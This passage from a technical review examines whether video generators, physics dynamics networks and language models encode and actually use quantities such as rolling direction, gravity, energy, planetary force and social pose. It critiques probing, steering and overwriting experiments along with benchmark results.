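Without the reset, the same probes mostly failed. The median R² over all tests was 0.16, and 26 of 57 scores were negative. The readings still rose and fell with the true values, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the error was mainly in the scale and the zero point.

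The new scenes varied the rolling and colliding balls, and the probes had to predict direction, speed, momentum and radius. None of these tests involved gravity or launch angle, so the best evidence for quantities that are barely visible in the input comes from a single kind of scene.

### Steering works for one quantity

Kneifl and colleagues tested steering on 52 starting noises from which each model produces a ball rolling left. During the first 10 of 40 sampling steps, they pushed one layer's activations towards the probe's direction for "right". The ball then rolled right in 45% of Wan's clips, 35% of CogVideoX's and 31% of Open-Sora's. Prompting for a ball that rolls right worked in 30%, 2% and 4% of clips, respectively.

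The control push towards "left" reversed no balls, but it damaged many clips. All of Open-Sora's balls had clearly rolled left before the push, but only a third still did afterwards, and the rest showed no clear motion to either side.

Rolling direction is the only quantity that passed such a test. Kneifl and colleagues have no causal evidence for speed, gravity, launch angle, approach angle, momentum, kinetic energy, mass or radius. The obstacle is partly technical, because steering worked only with a probe that has separate weights for every token, and 200 clips are too few to train one for the harder quantities. Probes trained on averaged activations give a single steering direction for all tokens, and adding it to every token smeared the picture or shifted the whole scene before it changed the ball's motion.

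### Running the sampler backwards

Adding random noise to a clip may produce a latent that the model would never pass through on its way to that clip. Esmati and colleagues avoid this in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* by reversing the sampler. They start from the clean latent and subtract the step that the model would have taken:

z(t) ≈ z(t + Δ) − Δ · v(z(t + Δ), t + Δ)

This reverse step is approximate, because the exact one would need v at the earlier point, which is still unknown. The error shrinks as the steps get smaller. With 100 steps in Wan, linear probes distinguished possible from impossible clips with 82% accuracy. With 20 steps, accuracy fell to 57%, although the model could still rebuild the video with only a mild loss of quality.

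Esmati and colleagues probed small versions of three video generators, Wan, CogVideoX and LTX-Video, on the IntPhys and InfLevel benchmarks. Wan's probes averaged 81.27% halfway between noise and video, compared with 71.36% for a version of the encoder V-JEPA 2. All three generators beat all four encoders tested. On IntPhys 2, the advantage disappeared and every model scored between about 55 and 68%.

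Linear probes on the input latents scored 50%, which is chance. The paper concludes from this that the transformer constructs the physical signal itself. That conclusion calls for caution because Ghorbani found, using different clips, that linear readouts of Wan's latents also failed even though the latents contained the information.

*The Invisible Hand of Physics* reports probe results for only two exact quantities, the starting position and starting velocity of a ball on a curved path. Probes predicted position with an R² of at least 0.99 in all three generators. For velocity, R² was 0.88 in Wan and at least 0.99 in the other two. Probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did about as well. The dataset also records mass, but the paper reports no probe for it.

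The transformer blocks where plausibility was easiest to read differed from those that influenced it most. The easiest to read were block 22 of 30 in Wan, block 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and block 17 of 28 in LTX-Video. The researchers then added noise to one block at a time while the model generated a video, and applied the plausibility probe to the result. In Wan, noise had the largest effects in the first nine blocks, peaking around blocks 3 to 5. CogVideoX was also most sensitive to noise in its early blocks, and LTX-Video in both its early and late blocks.

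This experiment provides little evidence about whether the generators use the signal that the probes find. The noise disturbs everything in a block, including colour and shape, and a disturbance in an early block passes through all the later ones. Worse picture quality may also lower the plausibility score that the probe gives a clip. Steering along the probe's direction, as Kneifl and colleagues did for rolling, would be a more specific test.

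### Generators against encoders

Punzo and colleagues seem to contradict the claim that generators beat encoders, since their best result comes from V-JEPA, an encoder. That result is on MVP, a benchmark of paired clips that look alike but differ in whether the event is possible. A pair counts as correct only if the probe gets both clips right, so guessing would succeed on a quarter of pairs.

The models' ranking depends on the probe. The table gives the percentage of pairs (MVP) or groups of four (IntPhys 2) that each model's best layer got right. The attentive probe processes the tokens as a sequence.

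| Benchmark and probe | V-JEPA | VideoMAE | LTX-Video (generator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVP, linear | 47.5 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MVP, attentive | 95.0 | 91.9 | 83.0 |
| IntPhys 2, linear | 48.4 | 31.4 | 49.7 |
| IntPhys 2, attentive | 64.7 | 73.9 | 48.4 |

The generator scores slightly higher than V-JEPA on both benchmarks with linear probes but comes last with attentive probes. The linear result fits Esmati and colleagues' finding, which used only linear probes. The choice of videos can't explain much of the disagreement, because nearly 60% of the MVP pairs that Punzo and colleagues used come from IntPhys and InfLevel. A linear probe on averaged tokens favours a model that has already combined the frames, while an attentive probe can do some of the combining itself.

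Other differences in protocol may matter too. Punzo and colleagues gave every model 16 frames and probed four depths, whereas Esmati and colleagues gave their generators 81 or 97 frames and probed every block. Punzo and colleagues also scored more strictly, and their only generator was LTX-Video, while the 81% result is for Wan. Neither study shows that one way of training is better for learning physics, because the models also differ in size and training data.

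### Copying the nearest example

A generator whose activations reveal a ball's speed may still move the ball wrongly. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional videos of balls that roll, collide or fall in an arc. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and had to generate the rest.

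For a ball moving at constant speed, the best-trained model had a velocity error of 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes it was trained on. The measuring method alone had an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. Neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced this error. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

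The models' mistakes brought their videos closer to the most similar training examples. Kang and colleagues trained one model only on fast balls and then gave it opening frames showing slow ones. The balls sped up after those frames, whereas a model that had learned the law of inertia would have kept their speed constant. When the training set also contained mirrored videos, some slow balls reversed direction. Similarity depended mostly on colour, then on size, speed and shape, so a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

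More varied training did help with new combinations of familiar objects. When the model was trained on 60 object combinations instead of 6, people judged 10% of the clips showing new combinations to be physically abnormal, down from 67%.

These models had at most 456 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and they learned only from coloured shapes. Their failure doesn't prove that large generators work the same way. In this study, too, all balls had the same density, so the models could infer mass from size.

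### The gravity of generated clips

Newer benchmarks test large generators directly. *PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten of them a first frame and a prompt that stated the gravity, friction and starting speed. It estimated the gravity in each generated clip by tracking the objects and replaying the scene in a simulator with different values until the motion matched. On simulated videos with correct physics, this method had a gravity error of 3.6%.

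The best generator, MiniMax-H3, had an error of 73.5%. In one clip whose prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², objects moved as if gravity were 11.8 m/s², which is stronger than Earth's. Within a scene, the correlation between requested and measured gravity ranged from −0.13 to +0.16 across the ten models, compared with +0.77 for the correct videos.

CogVideoX-1.5 had a gravity error of 114.5%, although Kneifl and colleagues had decoded gravity from it with an R² of 0.90. The two numbers measure different abilities. The probes decoded gravity from a finished clip that already obeyed it, while Li and colleagues required the model to turn a number in a prompt into motion. Much of the error also arose because the objects in CogVideoX's clips barely moved. They covered only 3% of the correct distance on average, and people judged just 23% of the clips measurable. MiniMax-H3's result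 is more informative because its objects moved and 96% of its clips were measurable.

Li and colleagues reduced these errors by fine-tuning a version of Wan 2.2 on simulated videos with known physical values. On kinds of interaction left out of the training, its gravity error fell from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, depending on the training and the prompts. Its speed error fell from 93.1% to about 15%. Accuracy on outcomes, such as whether a moving book knocks over a can, did not always improve when these errors fell.

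A benchmark can also avoid the problem of numbers in prompts by testing ratios. A ball released from rest should fall four times as far in twice the time, whatever the strength of gravity. *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight generators on 23 tasks of this kind, from pendulums to shadows. The score is 1 when the ratio is exactly right and decreases with the proportional error, so a ball that fell three times as far instead of four would score 0.75.

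The two best models, Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax-H3, averaged 0.76 for ratios within one object's behaviour and 0.67 for comparisons between objects. The six open-weight models scored between 0.35 and 0.56 on the within-object ratios for motion and energy. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026), which includes 40 tasks, also found that models that produce smooth motion can still fail explicit physical tests.

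Even 0.67 is less impressive than it sounds. If one pendulum is twice as long as another, its swing should take 1.41 times as long, but a model that gave both the same period would still score 0.71. Cui and colleagues found that MiniMax-H3 understated the differences between objects in 77% of its clips and Seedance 2.5 in 74%. At each model's median rate, a response that should be twice as large comes out only about 1.26 times as large in Seedance 2.5 and about 1.12 times in MiniMax-H3.

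Probes for speed or gravity would not detect this kind of error. They show whether the activations reflect the value of a quantity in a given clip, but a correct prediction also depends on how the model relates one quantity to another.

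## Energy and conservation laws in dynamics models and language models

A physicist can use energy conservation to calculate how high a pendulum will swing without following its motion moment by moment. A network that predicts one moment at a time doesn't need to use energy, and experiments so far suggest that energy may play little part in its predictions even when a probe can read it.

### The energy of a pendulum

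The state of a pendulum consists of its angle from the vertical, θ, and its angular velocity, ω. In units that set mass, length and gravity to 1, its total energy is

E = ½ω² + (1 − cos θ)

The first term is kinetic energy and the second is gravitational potential energy. The table shows this calculation for two states, along with the state 0.02 time units later.

| | θ (radians) | ω | E | Next θ | Next ω |
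|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest at 60° | 1.047 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.047 | −0.017 |
| Passing the lowest point | 0 | 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.020 | 1.000 |

The next states come from two rules: θ increases by 0.02 · ω, and ω decreases by 0.02 · sin θ. Neither rule contains the energy E. A network that has learned both can predict the motion, and the energy of its predictions will stay nearly constant as a side effect. Energy alone wouldn't be enough to predict the motion, because these two states have the same energy but different next states.

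Other predictions do depend on energy. The largest angle the pendulum will reach satisfies cos θ_max = 1 − E, which gives 60° for both states. To get that answer from the second state in one step, a network has to combine θ and ω into the energy or an equivalent quantity.

### Overwriting the energy

Liao and Cao trained a small network to predict a pendulum's next state from θ and ω, then tested whether it uses energy by overwriting the energy with a donor state's value. If h and h′ are the activations for the state and the donor, and u is the direction of a ridge probe for E, scaled to length 1, the overwriting replaces h with

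h + u(u · h′ − u · h)

Liao and Cao define τ as the correlation between the change in an output g and the energy difference between donor and target, τ = corr(Δg, ΔE).

The probe predicted the energy with an R² of 1.00. Replacing the energy had no consistent effect on the network's next-state prediction (τ = −0.01), but it did have a consistent effect on a second output, the pendulum's largest angle (τ = +0.97). Random directions and probes trained on shuffled energies gave values near 0.

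Liao and Cao repeated the test on other systems, including Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million parameters that other researchers had pretrained on differential equations. They gave it 512 fluid flows from the NS-Sines dataset.

| System | Quantity | R² | τ for next state | τ for a target that depends on the quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
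| Particle pulled towards a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Planetary orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

For a one-dimensional wave, energy was not readable from the next-state network, which had an R² of 0.13, compared with 0.99 for a network trained to output the energy. This is because the wave's next state is a weighted sum of its current values, while its energy is a sum of squares, so a network can predict the wave perfectly without squaring anything.

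### How much the two outputs show

The +0.97 comes from a small extra network, called a head. Liao and Cao froze the original network, which predicts only the next state, and trained the head to compute the energy-dependent target from the original network's activations. A head that does this well must respond to whatever encodes energy in those activations, and the probe has already found a direction that encodes it. A high τ is therefore likely whether or not the original network uses energy. Alam's steering experiment had a similar flaw because it measured the output of the probe itself.

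Liao and Cao's main claim is that the training objective determines whether a model uses a conserved quantity. Testing this requires networks trained on different objectives from the start. The two wave networks are the closest to such a test, but they only show that the objective affects whether energy is readable from a network, and the network may not use energy even when it is readable.

The −0.01 is also open to question. Liao and Cao reduce the next state to a single output coordinate. If this is the angular velocity and the network does use energy, a higher energy value would make the pendulum swing faster. The angular velocity would then rise when the pendulum swings one way and fall when it swings the other. Over many pairs, the two effects would cancel and τ would be close to 0. The slopes that Liao and Cao report alongside τ have the same weakness. Measuring the size of the change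 regardless of its sign would avoid it.

Redundancy is a further complication, since overwriting one direction leaves any other copies of the energy intact. Liao and Cao varied the width of the pendulum network and measured τ for the energy-dependent target:

| Hidden width | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ | +0.36 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.37 | +0.19 |

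Liao and Cao attribute the fall beyond a width of 16 to extra copies of the energy. If copies can hide most of the effect here, they could also hide it in next-state prediction, so Liao and Cao overwrote 5 and then 16 directions at once. The prediction still changed no more than it did when they overwrote random directions. Apart from the problem with signs, this is their best evidence that the network doesn't use energy.

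Under a more conservative calculation, τ for the pendulum's energy-dependent target was only +0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.06 to +0.28, while τ for the next state stayed at −0.01. The difference between the two outputs is statistically reliable, but its size depends heavily on how τ is calculated.

A probe may also find the wrong direction to overwrite. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that ordinary probes partly follow directions that have little effect on a model's later computation. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect made steering much more successful and hardly reduced their ability to detect the concept. Even if τ is near 0 for one direction, the network may therefore use the same quantity through another.

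Unlike energy, linear momentum is a weighted sum of velocities, which are among the network's outputs, so overwriting momentum shifts the prediction for purely algebraic reasons. For two masses on a spring, Liao and Cao report a τ of −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation, and elsewhere they give −0.69 for what seems to be the same case. At least one of these figures must measure something other than τ as they define it. Kneifl and colleagues' momentum scores for video generators come from probes alone, so they don't show whether the generators use momentum.

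### Energy and failures in new conditions

Liao and Cao also trained twelve models on a task solvable using either the relevant quantity or a shortcut that worked only in training. A probe could read the quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but in new conditions six models had an accuracy of 1.00 and the other six had 0.14. The difference between τ for the energy-like target and τ for the model's own output averaged +0.66 in the successful models and −0.13 in the others. Across all twelve, this difference correlated with accuracy at 0.97.

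That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the models form two tight clusters and a line through two clusters nearly always fits well. The experiment shows that the measure can separate models that rely on a shortcut from models that don't, but not that a slightly higher value means slightly better accuracy. Liao and Cao have yet to try the measure on a large model's real task. The probe's failure is the more important result, because selecting models by R² would have meant approving all twelve.

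For a safety rule that limits energy, it may not matter much whether the model uses energy internally. If the model predicts θ and ω correctly, a checker can calculate E from them with the formula above. Language models present a harder problem with intentions. Being able to read an intention from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it, and no formula can calculate an intention from a predicted scene.

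### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A quantity calculated from a prediction is reliable only when the prediction is accurate. A model that has learned the underlying law should remain accurate in situations unlike its training data and should need few examples to learn a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the second expectation using planetary motion in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

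A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model received the positions of the star and planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

According to Newton, a planet's next position depends on its state, meaning the relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which each label was a simple function of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each. A transformer that generalises in terms of the state should give similar predictions for planets in similar states. The fine-tuned copies often gave different predictions for such planets, and they also gave similar predictions for planets in very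 different states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they searched for a short formula that reproduced its predicted forces. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they ran the same search on a simple model that received the true states, the search found Newton's law all five times.

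That comparison is not quite fair, because the simple model received the planet's mass and the transformer received only positions. A planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, since doubling the mass doubles both the force and the resistance to acceleration. The transformer therefore could not infer the mass from the positions, and the size of the force cannot be calculated without the mass.

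Vafa and colleagues limited this problem. In the larger test, the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test orbit, so only the distance varied within an orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals more about the masses, and the search again found a wrong formula, F ∝ m₁/eʳ. The test on our solar system is the most convincing. They scaled the forces so that the largest one on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the transformer still failed.

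### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the released model for the position each token stands for, R² was only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate the distances on which gravity depends.

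Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using continuous coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the models would learn to recover from their own errors. Then they varied how many past positions the model could use:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

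A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue along it, as Kepler did. A model given only two can't do this and has to compute how gravity bends the path. Liu and colleagues conclude that a transformer with a long context has a Keplerian world model rather than no world model. The longer context also gave more accurate predictions, so training a model only to predict orbits doesn't favor learning forces.

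The force result is weaker evidence than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · a(t)

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force on a given planet. Rearranged, the acceleration is a weighted sum of three positions. If the activations contain the two past positions and the predicted one, a linear probe can recover the components of the force by addition and subtraction, even if the network never computes the force as such. Overwriting the force and checking whether the predicted planet changes course would be a better test, but Liu and colleagues used only probes.

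*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports another astronomical law inside a model, this one trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. The model's internal states oscillated at frequencies that followed Kepler's relation between an orbit's size and period almost exactly, with an exponent of −1.4991 compared with the law's −1.5. This shows that the model represents the period of each orbit accurately. It isn't strong evidence that the model contains the law, because any internal state that oscillates at the planets' orbital frequencies will obey the same relation.

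### Training on conserved quantities

Researchers can also train a model on a conserved quantity and see whether its predictions improve. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added a second output to an orbit model and trained the model to predict the planet's angular momentum there, which is constant along an orbit. They didn't use this output when forecasting, yet the forecasts improved. The experiment supports Liao and Cao's claim better than their frozen networks do, because the added objective changed the model itself and the test measured the model's own predictions. It doesn't show that the model calculates its forecasts from angular momentum, since the extra training could have improved its estimate of velocity.

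Christou and colleagues also built energy into a model of a pendulum shown in a series of images. The model estimates the angle θ and angular velocity ω once, from the first two images. It learns potential energy as a function of θ and calculates acceleration from the slope of that function. Over 400 steps, its average error in the angle was 0.22 radians, compared with 0.88 for a version of V-JEPA 2 that repeatedly predicted the next image's representation. But comparisons with models that learned acceleration directly, without an energy function, gave mixed results across systems and measures, so much of the improvement may come from tracking position and velocity explicitly.

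Velocity is difficult to infer from images even for models that control a pendulum well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three world models that choose actions, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on simple simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Each model predicted its own internal state several steps ahead, and the researchers compared this prediction with the state the model computed from the images that actually followed. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when these predictions were inaccurate, and inaccurate velocity was one of the two main causes of error the study identified.

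Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and suggest actions. When they planned with its predictions alone, the reward on the image-based pendulum dropped sharply. The removed parts had been compensating for poor predictions, so success at a task does not guarantee that a safety checker could rely on the predicted speeds.

### Springs in a language model

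Language models can continue a table of measurements, even though they receive no images or exact states. In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Qwen3-14B the positions, written as digits, of three masses connected by two springs. The model received between 32 and 512 time steps, then predicted the position of the third mass for the next 32, with the correct positions of the other two provided at each step. It had no special training for this task, and its predictions were more accurate with a longer history.

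Song and colleagues recorded the model's 5,120 activations at a range of layers just before each prediction and correlated each activation with physical quantities. The strongest correlations with kinetic energy, potential energy and their difference were in the middle layers. These correlations grew with the length of the history and were higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones. Total energy also correlated with the activations more strongly than random numbers of the same size did.

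The result for total energy is the least secure. Each comparison uses 20 trajectories, and total energy is constant within each one, so there are only 20 different values to match. If 5,120 unrelated numbers were also constant within each trajectory, the best of them would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. A fair control would assign one random number to each trajectory, because a control that draws a new number at every step would be too easy to beat. Song and colleagues don't specify which kind they used.

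The model can't determine the energy exactly because the prompt omits the masses and the stiffness of the springs, both of which vary between trajectories. Doubling all the masses and both stiffnesses would double the energy without changing any of the positions. The correlations must therefore reflect information in the positions, such as how far and how fast the masses move.

To look for signs that the model uses these activations, Song and colleagues also calculated how strongly a small change in each activation would affect the probability of the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, activations that correlated more with energy tended to have a larger influence, mostly in the middle layers. Failed forecasts showed no clear relationship, though most of them failed in the same way, by collapsing to a nearly constant value.

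This is suggestive, but an activation that correlates with energy may influence the prediction for some other reason. The method also revealed no clear relationship for position and velocity. The model must use recent positions to predict the next one, so the method can evidently miss quantities that the model uses. Song and colleagues considered steering the model but were unsure how to construct a direction for a continuous physical quantity. Liao and Cao's overwriting procedure is one way to do this, at least for quantities that a linear probe can decode.

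In a small test, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force on it at ten of them. They asked the models for the remaining values without telling them that the numbers were forces. Newton's law would have been enough to calculate these values, since within one orbit the force depends only on the planet's distance from the sun. Most of the answers were poor. Those models date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

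### The mass and size of named objects

A language model that checks a plan such as "put the anvil on the glass shelf" needs a rough estimate of the anvil's weight. It may well give the right answer when asked, but there is little evidence on whether its activations encode mass or size as quantities that its predictions depend on.

The closest evidence comes from *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025), which trained linear probes to tell whether a word stands for something big or small. Its word list includes abstract terms as well as physical objects, so the label partly reflects a metaphorical sense of size. Even for physical objects, such coarse categories don't show whether the model distinguishes 2 kilograms from 20.

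Researchers have tested position more thoroughly. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found that linear probes could read the spatial relation from Llama 3.2 almost perfectly. They also steered the model towards chosen relations and report that its output shifted to match. But these sentences state the relation, so the probe only has to recover a word from the input. The weight of an anvil isn't in the prompt, so the model would have to supply it from what it learned in training.

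Probes for mass would also need a control for word associations. *Anvil* often appears near *heavy* and *iron*, so a probe could learn to rank objects by these associations even if the model has no estimate of their mass in kilograms. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses static word vectors as a baseline for this purpose. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, learned from the words it tends to appear with. If a probe on a language model's activations predicts mass better than one on these vectors, the next step would be to overwrite the anvil's mass with a feather's in the activations and ask the model whether the shelf will hold.

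## People and their interactions in vision and video models

The experiments so far used balls, pendulums and planets. In a video of people, a model could encode three different things: that a person is present, how people are positioned and posed relative to each other, and what they are doing to or for each other. In Neuroscience News' *AI Still Falls Short in Understanding Human Social Interactions*, the cognitive scientist Leyla Isik gives the example of a self-driving car that has to distinguish two pedestrians having a conversation from two about to cross the street. The car needs all three kinds of information to do this.

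Distance and facing direction are physical quantities even when they describe people, because they have units. Whether one person is helping or restraining another can't be measured in units and depends partly on what both of them want.

### Ratings of three-second clips

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 silent clips of people in everyday situations. At least ten people rated each clip from 1 to 5 on features such as the size of the scene, the distance between the people and whether they were communicating. The researchers ran the clips through 348 image models and 8 video models, and trained ridge probes on 200 clips to predict the average ratings. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings on the other 50 clips.

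They also tested language models, which received captions instead of video. Each clip had one-sentence captions from at least five people. The table compares the vision model and the language model with the highest average scores.

| Rating | CLIP ViT-L/14 (sees frames) | MiniLM-L6 (reads captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Distance between people | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Facing each other | 0.78 | 0.53 |
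| Communicating | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Acting jointly | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Pleasantness | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.39 | 0.68 |

CLIP did as well as the language model on distance and better on facing, but much worse on acting jointly and emotional intensity. Averaged over all models, language models also did better than image models on acting jointly, emotional intensity and pleasantness, while the differences for communicating, facing and distance were not statistically significant.

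The language models had a large advantage because the people who wrote the captions had already interpreted the scene. Garcia and colleagues had asked them to describe "the actions and interactions" in the video, and captions of conversations often contained words like "talking". Shuffling the words in the captions made no significant difference for most ratings, so the scores depended mainly on which words were present. If inference means going beyond the input, these results are weak evidence that language models infer anything social. They do show that some of what people can put into a sentence after three seconds of video is not readable from the vision models.

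Vision models seem to encode faces much better than interactions. Garcia and colleagues also used the models to predict the brain activity of four people watching the clips. Among the 30 best models, the correlation was 0.47 to 0.55 for an area that responds to faces and 0.22 to 0.30 for two areas that respond to social interactions. This is indirect evidence, since a model can encode an interaction in a form that doesn't resemble brain activity.

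### Twelve numbers for position and direction

The social scores may be low because vision models don't encode where people are and which way they face in three dimensions. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, tested this on the same clips, leaving out 26 in which their software could not track both people. The software estimated the 3D positions of 45 points on each body, and Qin and Isik averaged these positions over each clip. They then reduced the resulting 270 numbers to 12, with three for the position of the midpoint between each person's eyes and three for the direction of each person's face.

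The table compares the body points alone with the activations of 351 vision models. It also shows how much the correlation rises on average when a probe receives the 12 numbers as well as a model's activations.

| Rating | Body points minus average vision model | Share of models beaten | Gain from adding the 12 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the scene | +0.06 | 93% | +0.06 |
| Distance between people | +0.05 | 74% | +0.08 |
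| Facing each other | +0.25 | 99% | +0.29 |
| Communicating | +0.07 | 76% | +0.15 |
| Physical interaction | +0.27 | 98% | +0.08 |

The 12 numbers alone did almost as well as all 270. A version without depth did much worse, with correlations 0.29 lower on average than the full set. Vision models whose activations predicted the 12 numbers better also tended to predict the social ratings better. Across models, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.66 for facing and 0.52 for communicating, but 0.00 for the size of the scene.

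The largest gain, for whether two people face each other, is the least surprising because the answer follows almost directly from their positions and directions. It shows that vision models do poorly on a geometric, and therefore physical, quantity. The gain of 0.15 for communicating is more informative, since two people can face each other without communicating.

Although 351 models were tested, the evidence for these gains is limited because all of them were scored on the same 47 clips. A correlation of 0.5 measured on 47 clips has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.69. Qin and Isik report that the gains are highly significant, but their test shuffles scores between versions of the models, so it shows that the gain is consistent across models but not that it would recur with new clips. In the comparison of body points alone with vision models, only the advantage for facing was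 significant.

The probes may also have had too little training data. For physical interaction, body points alone beat the average model by 0.27, but adding the 12 numbers to a model's activations helped by only 0.08. A probe that combined the two sources well should do at least about as well as pose alone. With up to 4,732 activations and only 177 training clips, the probe may have fitted accidental patterns in the activations.

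A model can also score low on a probe even though it contains pose information. Qin and Isik got most of their pose estimates from a network called 4D Humans. When they probed its internal layers, these predicted all five ratings worse than the average vision model did. The network computes body positions from those same layers, although a second model corrected the depth. The layers therefore contained most of the pose information, but in a form that a linear probe trained on a few clips could not use.

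### Training on human similarity judgements

Most of these vision models are older image models. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested newer video encoders, including V-JEPA 2, on a task that needs no rating scales. They showed 245 participants sets of three clips from the same collection, told them to focus on what the people in the clips were doing, and asked which clip was the odd one out. They used the 49,484 answers to measure the similarity of each pair of clips by how often participants grouped the two together.

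A model's similarities come from the distances between its activations for the clips. The score is the squared rank correlation between these distances and the human similarities, not the R² of a probe. The highest expected score is about 0.213, because people disagree with each other.

Before fine-tuning, the best language model given captions scored 0.134, only slightly more than the best video model, X3D-M, at 0.124. In the odd-one-out task itself, they agreed with people 70.4% and 68.5% of the time, respectively. Two versions of V-JEPA scored just 0.058 and 0.086, which is more striking than the language model's small lead because V-JEPA scored 98% on the impossible events of IntPhys.

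Garcia and Isik suggest that video models emphasise movement and objects, while a caption can distinguish "friends boxing for fun" from "strangers fighting angrily". The scoring method could also explain the low scores. A caption leaves out most of the scene, while an encoder's activations reflect the background, lighting and camera angle. These details all affect the distance between activations, but a trained probe can ignore them, so an encoder could contain the social information and still score badly when the score is based on distances.

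The fine-tuning changed fewer than 2% of each model's parameters. If people judged clips A and B to be alike and C to be the odd one out, the training penalty was

max(0, d(A, B) − d(A, C) + 0.2)

where d is the distance between two clips' activations. If d(A, B) is 0.5 and d(A, C) is 0.6, the order is already right but the penalty is still 0.1, because the training demands a margin of 0.2. A second penalty compared the distances within larger groups of clips with the human similarities.

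On 50 clips left out of training, V-JEPA 2 rose to 0.172 and the smaller V-JEPA 2.1 to 0.165, both above the language model. Training on caption similarities instead of human judgements gave a score of only 0.123. The fine-tuned models must therefore have learned something from human judgements that the captions did not supply.

The best evidence that this carries over to new conditions comes from PHASE, a set of animations in which two geometric shapes interact. The researchers trained a probe on 400 animations and tested it on 100 others. It classified 55% of the interactions correctly with the original V-JEPA 2.1 and 81% with the fine-tuned model, close to the 83% agreement among people. The shapes have no faces or bodies, so the improvement can't come only from better encoding of human poses.

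Garcia and Isik conclude that the original models already contain the social information and need only a little fine-tuning to make it usable. The small number of changed parameters is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because fine-tuning can also add information. They also didn't test whether V-JEPA uses the information when it predicts what happens next. The judgements came from people recruited through one American university, with an average age of 19.5, so "human-like" here means agreeing with that group.

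### Social scenes in generated videos

Video generators offer a more direct test of prediction because they have to show what people do next. *SVBench* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns 15 psychology experiments into 135 prompts that describe only visible behaviour. In one, a woman repeatedly fails to reach a pen under a table while a boy stands nearby watching. The prompt doesn't mention help, so the generator has to show the boy helping without being told to.

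The vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro answered five yes/no questions about each video: whether the expected behaviour occurs, whether the video follows the prompt, whether the behaviour makes social sense, whether cues such as gaze are clear, and whether the video looks plausible. The score is the share of yes answers. The prompts came in three versions, with fewer social cues in the harder ones.

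| Generator | Overall | Many cues | Some cues | Few cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 Pro | 79.6% | 73.8% | 84.8% | 79.4% |
| Veo 3.1 | 72.4% | 66.6% | 74.4% | 75.8% |
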